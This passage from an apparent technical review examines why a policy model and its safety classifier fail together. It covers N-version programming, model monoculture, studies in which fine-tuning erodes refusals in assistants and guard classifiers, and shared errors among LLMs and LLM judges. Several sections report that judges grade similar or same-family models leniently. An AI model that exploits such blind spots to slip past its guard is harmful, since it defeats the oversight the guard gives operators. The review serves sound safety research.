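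Failures overlapped even between the two campuses, which are on opposite sides of the United States. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

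Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' published experiments. They also objected that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because in their own experiment faults in unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes made both fail on the same input. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since rejected independence for another 20 programs. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the point about faults is sound and applies to models too. Two models can fail on the same input for different internal reasons, so comparing their weights can't establish how often they fail together.

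By the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, one program failed on average 7 times in 10,000 and a vote among three failed 0.4 times in 10,000, so redundancy still helped. They claimed only that the programs didn't fail independently on this problem, and that predictions that assume independence might be too optimistic.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

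Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of faulty programs. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65 per cent) and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55 per cent), so switching systems helped only a little. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of a shared base model, because most of the agent systems ran several models. But it suggests that having different suppliers is weak evidence that two components will fail independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs to 131, from 387 for a single program.

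### Choosing components with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both versions do the same job and come from the same population of developers. A policy model and a safety classifier have different jobs and different training, so an input can be hard for one and easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions that developers deliberately build by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

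E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair fails together less often than two independent components would. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

In the earlier example, the policy model fails on 41 per cent of the hard tenth of inputs and 1 per cent of the rest. The hard inputs might be crowded screenshots. One classifier works from the same screenshots and misjudges 55 per cent of the crowded ones and 5 per cent of the others. A second classifier works from the phone's own list of on-screen elements and misjudges 1 per cent of the crowded screens and 11 per cent of the others, perhaps because some apps provide poor lists. Both classifiers have an overall error rate of 10 per cent, so they would score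 the same on a benchmark with this mix of screens. But the policy model and the first classifier fail together on 2.3 per cent of inputs, while the policy model and the second classifier fail together on 0.14 per cent, which is below the 0.5 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

Those numbers are invented, but aircraft designers apply the same idea by fitting instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call this functional diversity in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They also describe how Ammann and Knight reran programs from the 27-version study on slightly altered copies of inputs that had made them fail. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault. Even a single set of weights may therefore make different errors as actor and as checker if the two roles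 receive different views of the screen, but how much the errors differ depends on the weakness behind them.

Diversity has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used differently designed software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against doing so for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is itself a defence against errors in the requirements. An operator who insists on a guard from another model family would similarly have to give up the best available guard if it came from the policy model's family.

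Improving both components can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If a developer repairs both a policy model and its guard with the same collection of known attacks, both should improve on those attacks. The remaining failures of both models may then be mostly on attacks missing from the collection.

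### Algorithmic monoculture

A farm that grows a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, traces the same argument in computing to Geer and colleagues, who applied it to operating systems in 2003, and to Bommasani and colleagues, who applied it to shared machine-learning models. If many organisations make decisions with one model, their outcomes become more alike, and they share errors that would otherwise have differed.

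This version of the argument concerns many separate systems, whereas a policy model and its guard are parts of one system. Popular open-weight models can cause shared failures both within a system and across systems. If many operators run the same agent with the same guard, an attacker who finds an input that defeats one pair can reuse it against the others.

Ghanem applies the argument to software security, where language models now write code (the builder), review and protect it (the defender), and search it for exploitable flaws (the breaker). Ghanem uses the same covariance formula as Littlewood and Miller, with one difficulty function for the chance that the builder introduces a flaw and another for the chance that the checker misses it.

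Ghanem expects the covariance to be larger when the roles share a "generative substrate", which includes training data, model weights, safety training and the surrounding tools and prompts. He reasons that a model tends to write code that it rates as likely to be correct, so a model that rates a flawed pattern as correct is prone both to produce the flaw and to overlook it.

Ghanem also criticises the usual evidence of independence. The IEEE standard for checking software requires the checking organisation to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer, but two companies can meet all three conditions and still fine-tune their models from the same base. He proposes instead dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from independent sources. A result of 1 indicates independence. In the first example above, the classifier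 missed 49 per cent of the policy model's errors and 10 per cent of dangerous inputs overall, so the ratio would be about 4.9.

Another remedy is to use a checker that isn't a language model. Ghanem treats a fixed program that looks for a known kind of memory error as independent for that kind of error, because it doesn't make judgements the way a model does. However, the program can't detect anything else. For a phone agent, the equivalent might be a rule that blocks every payment above a set amount. The rule would still block those payments if a fake alert fooled the agent, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a message to the wrong person.

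Ghanem states that nobody has yet measured whether builder, defender and breaker fail together, and he labels the claim a hypothesis.

### From the same base to the same blind spots

The weak step in the monoculture argument is inferring shared blind spots from a shared base. That inference is certain only for identical copies of a program, which Littlewood and colleagues note repeat every design fault when given identical inputs. Fine-tuning makes the two models different, although parts of them may stay identical. If both use the same frozen image encoder, as JudiAct and Qwen3-VL-4B do, they lose the same details, but one model may learn to use a remaining detail that the other doesn't learn to use.

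Ghanem's mechanism is most plausible when the checker relies on the same judgement that produced the error, as when a developer prompts an unmodified model to review its own answers. A classifier trained on harm labels can learn to flag content that its base model readily writes. The HarmBench results in He et al. fit this distinction, since JudiAct stopped far more of the assistant's harmful answers than the unmodified model did.

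Two models from the same base can make highly correlated errors for reasons other than the shared base. In the Eckhardt and Lee example, differences in input difficulty alone produced a correlation of 0.30. The effect of sharing a base can be estimated by testing the policy model on the same inputs with two equally accurate guards, one from the same base and one from another. Only the difference between the two guards' error correlations with the policy model can be attributed to the shared base. If the policy model and guard have error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, each additional 0.1 of correlation adds about 0.65 percentage points to the joint failure rate.

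The size of that difference has to be measured by experiment, because none of these formulas gives it. A large departure from independence is easy to detect. Among 50 errors by the policy model, an independent guard with a 10 per cent error rate would miss about five, while a guard with a correlation of 0.3 would miss about 25. The effect of sharing a base may be much harder to isolate. If sharing a base raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.35, the guard would miss about 28 of the 50 errors instead of 25, a difference that chance could easily produce.

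## Experiments on what further fine-tuning damages

Fine-tuning a policy model and a safety classifier from the same base can make them fail on different inputs. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's existing safety behaviour, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Both models are at risk because developers train them further and often update them again after release.

### How training for one job overwrites another

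Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a task loss, which measures how far the model's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. If every example is a cooking question or a grammar exercise, the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon, so training can change that response without raising the loss.

Some change is likely, because the same weights process every input. Suppose a layer with weight matrix W receives the vector x for a training example, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, Wx. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by −ηgxᵀ. For another input, which reaches the layer as x′, the output then changes by

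−ηg(x·x′).

The more x′ overlaps with x, the larger the change. A model separates harmful from harmless requests along certain directions in its activations, and the task loss does not prevent g from pointing along those directions. Researchers call the loss of previously learned abilities during further training catastrophic forgetting.

The formula also implies that training does little damage when the model already gives the desired answers, because g is then small. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two public sets of everyday questions, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. The model became much more willing to fulfil harmful requests after training on the original answers, but only slightly more willing after training on its own. Most of the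 damage therefore came from the new content rather than the training process itself, which fits the formula.

Fine-tuning on many kinds of harmless content can make a model easier to attack. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports this for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on school maths, sentiment labels or code.

Safety behaviour may also be more fragile than other abilities. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 that resisted every attack in a test. After full fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, 59.6 per cent of attacks succeeded against one version and 85.7 per cent against the other. Two abilities from earlier training, including answering science questions, declined much less. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning disrupting a fragile mechanism near the output that routes harmful requests to a refusal. If that's right, a model could keep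 information about harm that it no longer acts on, and a probe or a classification head might still use it.

### Three safety classifiers trained on everyday instructions

Most experiments of this kind test assistants, but Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested three safety classifiers in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which is based on Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each classifier with a rank-8 adapter for three passes through 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and counted how often it refused.

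Hossain and colleagues also examined the models' activations. They ran 80 prompts, half of them harmful, through the original classifier and recorded the activation at the last token in several layers. They subtracted the harmful group's average from each harmful activation and did the same for the harmless group. They then appended as many as 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, multiplied by five, to ensure that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts would dominate the result. Finally, they used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to extract the 32 strongest directions, which they call the safety subspace.

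A second measure, the Fisher score, describes how well a layer separates the two classes:

separation = ‖μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)‖ / (σ(harmful) + σ(harmless)),

where μ is a group's average activation and σ is its average spread. The score is high when the groups are far apart compared with their width.

The third measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares a model before and after fine-tuning. For each version, the researcher makes a table K of the similarity between every pair of prompts' activations. CKA is then

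HSIC(K, K₀) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(K₀, K₀)),

where K₀ is the original model's table and HSIC measures how far two tables vary together. The formula has the same form as a correlation coefficient. A CKA of 1 means that the prompts have kept their arrangement relative to one another, even if all the activations have moved.

The table gives the results for the original classifier, the fine-tuned one, and one fine-tuned with the remedy Hossain and colleagues propose. The last two columns are for the final layer.

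| Classifier | Refusal rate (original → fine-tuned → with remedy) | Class separation (same order) | CKA (fine-tuned → with remedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% → 75% | 0.68 → 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.98 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% → 20% | 0.97 → 1.01 → 1.08 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% → 15% → 25% | 0.62 → 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.83 → 0.83 |

Granite Guardian lost its refusals entirely. Hossain and colleagues report that 77 per cent of the movement in its activations fell within the safety subspace, and infer that classifiers are brittle because they concentrate safety in a few directions. A comparison of three classifiers that differ in size, maker and training can't really test that idea. The 77 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the subspace's 32 directions come from only 58 different prompts. They probably capture many ordinary differences between those prompts,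 such as topic, as well as harmfulness.

Another doubt is whether the zeros for Granite Guardian reflect forgetting or a numerical fault in the fine-tuned model. The distance between its class averages and the similarity of its activations to the original ones also came out as 0.00. Forgetting would normally leave at least a small difference between prompts. A numerical fault could produce exact zeros and would also explain why the model's outputs were incoherent. Only repeating the experiment could settle which explanation is correct.

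Hossain and colleagues conclude that class separation and CKA predict safety behaviour better than the distance that activations move. The results for the other two classifiers don't support this well. WildGuard's class separation rose slightly while its refusals almost disappeared, and Llama Guard 3 refused more often although its separation fell. Both had a CKA of 0.83, even though their refusal rates moved in opposite directions.

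### A penalty that protects the safety directions

The proposed remedy adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · average of Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h − h₀)‖².

Here h is the activation on a safety prompt of the model being trained, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same prompt, and U projects their difference onto the safety subspace. The sum runs over the chosen layers and the average over the safety prompts. F gives more weight to directions in which the activations are large. The method lowers λ when the task and the penalty push the model's weights in the same direction, and raises it when they conflict.

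Training can still change the model freely outside the protected directions. The developer needs a copy of the original model and a set of harmful and harmless prompts, but no new labels for the task.

With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts, compared with 17 originally. Hossain and colleagues also gave WildGuard harmful requests from four public benchmarks and had Llama Guard 3 judge its responses. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 3.6 per cent with the penalty. But for physical harm, the rate was zero for both the original and the ordinary fine-tuned model, and 10 per cent for the protected model. The researchers attribute this to having too few safety prompts about physical harm.

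### Refusal is a poor test of a classifier

With 20 prompts, each answer counts for five percentage points, so WildGuard's decline from 35 to 5 per cent is a change from seven refusals to one. The scoring was also crude, since it relied on a keyword search.

A larger problem is that these models are built to output labels, and a correct label need not contain any of the words that count as a refusal. Even before fine-tuning, the scoring put 90 per cent of Llama Guard 3's outputs and 65 per cent of WildGuard's in an ambiguous category, neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Llama Guard 3's refusal rate rose after fine-tuning and WildGuard's fell, but these changes don't show whether either model became a better or worse classifier, or how many harmful inputs it would mislabel. A direct test would measure missed harm and false alarms on labelled inputs.

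The training data also differed from what a careful developer would use. A hospital adapting a classifier would probably train it on labelled medical messages, whereas Alpaca trains a model to answer questions. The experiment is better evidence about turning a classifier into an assistant, which is close to what a developer does when they want one set of weights to serve as both.

### A policy model damaged by one narrow task

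Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied the effects of fine-tuning on a policy model. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small instruction-tuned VLM from Google, on 1,500 questions and answers about photographs of faces. The answers were racist, so unlike the Alpaca experiments, this one used harmful data in a narrow domain.

Gulati and Raval then tested the model on unrelated material, using 150 text prompts and 250 questions about ordinary images. The model answered each question three times, another VLM scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst score. The original model averaged 1.37 on the images. With a rank-128 adapter, the fine-tuned model averaged 70.71 on images and 41.19 on text. With a rank-8 adapter, it averaged 39.12 on images but only 1.19 on text.

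A developer who tested the rank-8 model on text alone would have found almost nothing wrong, which is a practical reason to test any fine-tuned VLM with images. This result doesn't prove that images themselves bring out the damage, because the two test sets contained different questions and every training example included an image.

The damage was easier to cause than to repair. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 safe examples from another domain lowered the image score from 70.71 to 40.79 (lower is better). Gulati and Raval also tried steering, which subtracts the average difference between the damaged and original models' activations while the model runs. Steering lowered the score to 50.36 at best, and stronger steering at one of the two layers they tried raised it back to 69.09.

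The paper also claims that fine-tuning on data with only 10 per cent harmful examples does substantial damage. The score for that run is 39.12 ± 1.51, identical to the score for the rank-8 adapter trained entirely on harmful data. One figure may be a copying error, so the claim needs confirmation. The study used a single model, and although the paper's title refers to agents, the model answered questions and took no actions.

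### What adding vision does to a language model

Every VLM assembled from a language model has already gone through one large round of further training to learn to use images. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured how this training affected Llama 2 Chat 7B, a language model with extensive safety training. They used a classifier and an image filter to remove unsafe examples from the training data. They also tried adding safety training, either in the same run or afterwards.

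| Version of Llama 2 Chat | Successful attacks, text | Successful attacks, images | Harmless questions refused | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text only | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| With vision | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Vision and safety together | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Vision first, then safety | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |

Training the model to use images made it five times as easy to attack through text but hardly changed its other language abilities. It became easier to attack partly because it was less cautious in general. The original model refused 68 per cent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and the version with vision refused far fewer.

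Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 of such models as important for refusing harmful requests. Lee and colleagues found that, in those layers, the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations on harmful questions had dropped to about 0.5, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Later layers changed even more, but freezing them during training didn't prevent the loss of safety. Freezing layers 6 to 14 helped modestly, lowering average attack success across text and images from 75 per cent to about 66 per cent. Most of the improvement was on text, perhaps because the original model had learned to refuse only written requests.

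Audio models have the same weakness. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings chosen for their closeness to harmful material raised attack success rates from single digits to as much as 87.12 per cent across three models. Which recordings did the most damage depended on the design of the audio encoder.

### Blending two fine-tunes

Training on vision and safety together fixed most of the failures on images but left the model almost as easy to attack through text. Training on safety afterwards fixed both problems, but the model refused more often and was less accurate. The accuracy figure exaggerates the damage. Nearly all of the decline came from one benchmark, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0, while scores on the other two fell by 5.2 and 2.8 points. A score that close to zero looks more like a failure to answer in the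 required form than a loss of vision.

Lee and colleagues found a better compromise by blending weights. They started with the version that had vision and fine-tuned it in two ways, once for safety and once for conversation about images. They then averaged the two sets of weights:

θ(merged) = 0.4 θ(safety) + 0.6 θ(chat).

The merged model had an accuracy of 61.7 per cent, and only about 0.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. Mistral used the same technique to blend three checkpoints into Shieldstral. Lee and colleagues chose the merging ratio using the same measures they report, which may make the result look better than it is. Their overall comparison also leaves out refusals of harmless questions.

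The two fine-tunes resemble a policy model and a safety model made from one base. On harmful questions, the chat version's activations stayed close to those of the common starting point, while the safety version's moved away, with cosine similarity falling to nearly 0.7 in the higher layers. So safety training can make a model process harmful inputs differently from a model trained from the same base for another purpose, although this doesn't show that the two make different mistakes.

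Merging also leaves a system that needs a check without a second model to catch the errors the merged model still makes.

### Which harmless data does most damage

A training step most affects inputs that resemble the training example, so fine-tuning data similar to a model's original safety training data should do the most damage. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 base models. They safety-trained the models on examples that were either similar or dissimilar to a later task, then fine-tuned them on that task.

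With 5,000 safety examples, about 7 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs were harmful before fine-tuning on Alpaca. Afterwards, the figure was 44.7 per cent if the safety examples resembled Alpaca and 39.7 per cent if they didn't. The largest difference in the study was 10.33 percentage points. Similarity therefore had some effect, but most of the damage occurred either way. Similarity also didn't always increase the damage. With 1,000 safety examples, 56.3 per cent of outputs were harmful after Alpaca when the examples were selected at random, compared with 48.3 per cent when they resembled Alpaca.

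The format of the data made a bigger difference. Hsiung and colleagues sorted Alpaca into 20 groups by the model's activations and took 100 examples from a group of questions that ask for lists. Fine-tuning on these raised harmful outputs from 3.3 to 69.7 per cent in a model with the full safety training, compared with 64.0 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. The training data for a computer-use agent are also very uniform, since every answer is a short command, but this study didn't include such data.

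*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identified another risk in training a model to answer harmless requests that it is inclined to refuse. This can weaken its refusals in general, unless the model can fit the examples by learning a narrow exception. On a scale of harm from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.82 after such training and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. Llama Guard flagged none of the harmless examples, so screening the data for harmful content would not have given a developer a reason to remove them.

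In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and varied only how often the original model refused the requests. As the refusal rate rose from 6 to 88 per cent, the harm score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. Developers who want an agent to stop refusing legitimate tasks have good reason to collect requests that the original model refused. However, Wang and colleagues built their dataset deliberately, and examples from ordinary use might have a weaker effect.

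Their results also include a case where harmless fine-tuning did little damage. Three newer models scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on the same benchmark after training on a cleaned version of Alpaca. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse after 100 Alpaca examples in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The studies differ in their data cleaning and scoring, and possibly in how much of the model was trained. Harmless fine-tuning evidently can destroy safety behaviour, but it is difficult to predict how much damage it will do in a particular case.

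Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data can limit the damage. In the experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, adding examples equal to 3 per cent of the Alpaca data reduced harmful outputs from 39.7 to 17.3 per cent in the model whose safety training was dissimilar to Alpaca. Developers of base models can also try to make safety training more durable before they release the weights. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests such a method on Mistral and Qwen models, and both kept more of their safety score during later fine-tuning on Alpaca.

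### Safety scores that change from run to run

Measuring the damage is difficult too. Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from a Llama and a Mistral model and tested them on 440 unsafe instructions. They trained five models with each recipe, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples.

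Fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case that used the original answers, but the amount varied. Models trained with the same recipe fulfilled from 73 to 82 per cent of the unsafe instructions, a difference of about 40 instructions. Results also varied when the researchers tested a single model five times, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. This variation was generally larger after fine-tuning than before.

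Comparing the safety of two training methods requires several models from each method, trained with different seeds. Otherwise, a five-point difference between methods, like the one Hsiung and colleagues found between similar and dissimilar safety data, could be due to the seed. An operator deploys only one checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint repeatedly, with the settings its users will have, matters more than measuring variation between seeds.

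The score also depends on what counts as harm. Fraser and colleagues' main measure recorded only whether a model fulfilled a request. They also measured how toxic the responses to requests for hate speech were. Fine-tuning made the Mistral model's responses clearly more toxic on average, but changed the Llama model's much less. Two models can therefore fail at similar rates but differ in how severe their failures are.

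### One set of weights or two

A developer with a shared base can train one set of weights as both classifier and policy model, or fine-tune a separate copy for each. With a single set, the two objectives compete, as vision and safety did when Lee and colleagues trained on them together. Any later update for the policy model's task can also damage the classifier. Training the classifier could in turn change how the same weights respond to harmful requests, because its training data pair many such requests with labels instead of refusals. None of these experiments tested that effect.

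Separate fine-tunes avoid this interference because updating the policy model doesn't change the classifier's weights. Two adapters on one frozen base avoid it for the same reason. However, updating the policy model can affect a probe that reads its activations. If an update changes an activation from h to h + Δ, the probe's score before the sigmoid changes by w·Δ, even though the probe's weights w stay fixed.

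Using separate models requires more testing. Each model needs its own safety tests after every update, with images as well as text, and the classifier's tests should count wrong labels rather than refusals. The two models also need to be tested together, even if only the policy model has changed, because the update may cause it to make new kinds of errors.

In the earlier example, the policy model errs on 5 per cent of dangerous inputs and the classifier misses about half of those errors, so both fail on about 2.5 per cent. Suppose an update raises the policy model's error rate to 15 per cent. If the new errors are on blatant requests that the model used to refuse, the classifier might miss only a tenth of them, and the joint failure rate would rise to about 3.5 per cent. If the classifier misses half of the new errors too, the joint rate would rise to about 7.5 per cent. Testing the two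 models separately might not distinguish these cases.

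## Experiments on what models from one base still share

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harmful requests while leaving many of its other mistakes in place. Most evidence about the mistakes related models still share comes from ordinary exam questions, because the answers are known and researchers can compare hundreds of models.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Raw agreement overstates how alike two models are, since two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Random choices among those options would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On a Hugging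 Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choices.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore share more errors than two less accurate models from the same company.

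One pair of models on Helm is close to the shared-base case. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and the text-only Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong option on 97 per cent of the questions they both missed, which fits with Meta having built the vision model on the language model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them, so a developer's name is evidently an unreliable guide to whether two models are related.

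Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure called error consistency. Two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ that fail independently will both be right or both be wrong on a share

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of questions. Error consistency is then

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If two models are each 90 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, they should be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If the observed figure is 90 per cent, their error consistency is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. For equally accurate models, error consistency equals the failure correlation ρ.

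Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, has the same form as error consistency but uses the probabilities each model assigns to the answer options. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. CAPA therefore counts two models that confidently choose different wrong answers as disagreeing, whereas error consistency counts them as agreeing.

One study used CAPA, a measure of how similar models' mistakes are, to compare 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, pairing only models from different developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions than on easier ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and its cause is still unknown.

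Both measures treat all wrong options as equally tempting, but exam writers try to make some of them more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this with 38 newer models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, and included that in the agreement expected by chance. The excess agreement remained, and even the pairs whose open-ended answers differed most in meaning averaged 0.139 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The correction covers only which wrong answer a model picks, though, so some of the excess may still come from questions that most models get wrong.

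### How much another family helps

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) is the closest replication with vision-language models (VLMs). It tested 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about pictures. On the largest set, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The difference was between 0.13 and 0.15 on all three sets.

Suppose two VLMs each get 20 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the second would fail on 20 per cent of the questions the first got wrong. With the same-family correlation of 0.67, it would fail on about 74 per cent of them, and with the cross-family correlation of 0.53, on about 62 per cent. Choosing the second model from another family would therefore remove only about a fifth of the excess over the 20 per cent expected under independence.

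Models from one family also tend to ignore the image on the same questions. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) blurred parts of each image to measure how strongly the answer depended on it. The correlation between two models on this measure averaged 0.51 within families and 0.37 across them. Only four of the 15 pairs were from the same family, and on one of the three benchmarks the difference was just 0.05.

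Other recent studies found no family effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate quantities they could work out only roughly. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models, but it was not distinguishably higher for models from the same family than for models from different families. At a correlation of 0.59, answers from 30 different models contain about as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

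*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family resembled a large Qwen judge's errors more closely than a small Qwen judge's did. A two-stage check gained 10.0 points over the judge it replaced when their error consistency was lowest (0.34), but only 3.0 points when it was highest (0.65). With six arrangements and two judges, this is only suggestive, but it supports choosing a guard by its measured errors rather than its model family.

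Even models from the largest commercial developers share many errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, but the paper cites typical values of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

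### Judges that favour similar models

Errors that a classifier shares with the model it judges directly affect its judgments. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the judge overrated most models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models stronger than itself. A safety classifier that works the same way would pass harmful actions that both it and the policy model consider harmless, and would block some good actions by a policy model more capable than itself.

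Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models. They asked each model every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure the model's true accuracy and its CAPA similarity to the judge. The judge then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right but only 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama's true accuracy was higher than Qwen2.5-7B's (51 against 41 per cent).

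All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Adjusted for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Goel and colleagues point out that testing this would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

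Results are more mixed on whether judges favour answers from their own model family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank eight answers to medical questions. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did, but those answers included the judge's own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites an experiment with 20 judges and answers of equal quality, in which eight judges favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. It also cites a comparison of four open-weight families that excluded each judge's own answers and still found a same-family advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points.

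*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, provides the evidence closest to a safety classifier's job. Across 7,489 verdicts by judges from three model families, a judge was somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from the judge's own family. The analysis controlled for differences in how strict the judges were and how good each model's responses were. This leniency raises the joint failure rate because it applies to answers from the model the guard is supposed to check.

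### Harmless pictures with harmless words

Some weaknesses are common to nearly every model family. A photograph of a rooftop is harmless, and so is the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like", but together they may indicate that someone is thinking of suicide. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs recognise such combinations, using 8,187 pairs of real photographs and text. Human annotators labelled the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe.

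Palaskar and colleagues at Apple tested 17 VLMs, all from 2025 or earlier, and plotted detailed results for five. These models correctly labelled about 90 per cent of pairs in which the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe. When a safe picture and safe text combined into something unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20 and 55 per cent. A better image encoder would fix only some of these mistakes, because in 34 per cent of the errors on combinations, the model had labelled both the picture and the text correctly on their own.

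Across the full set, the best models reached an F1 of 74.6, compared with 91.0 for the human annotators. Models can score poorly for opposite reasons. About a third of the pairs are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 49 and an accuracy of 33 per cent. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from the same model line as CORA's phone agent, had an F1 of 51.9 and an accuracy of 40.8 per cent, so it must have flagged many harmless pairs. As a guard, such a model would mostly cause false alarms, whereas other VLMs would let more harm through.

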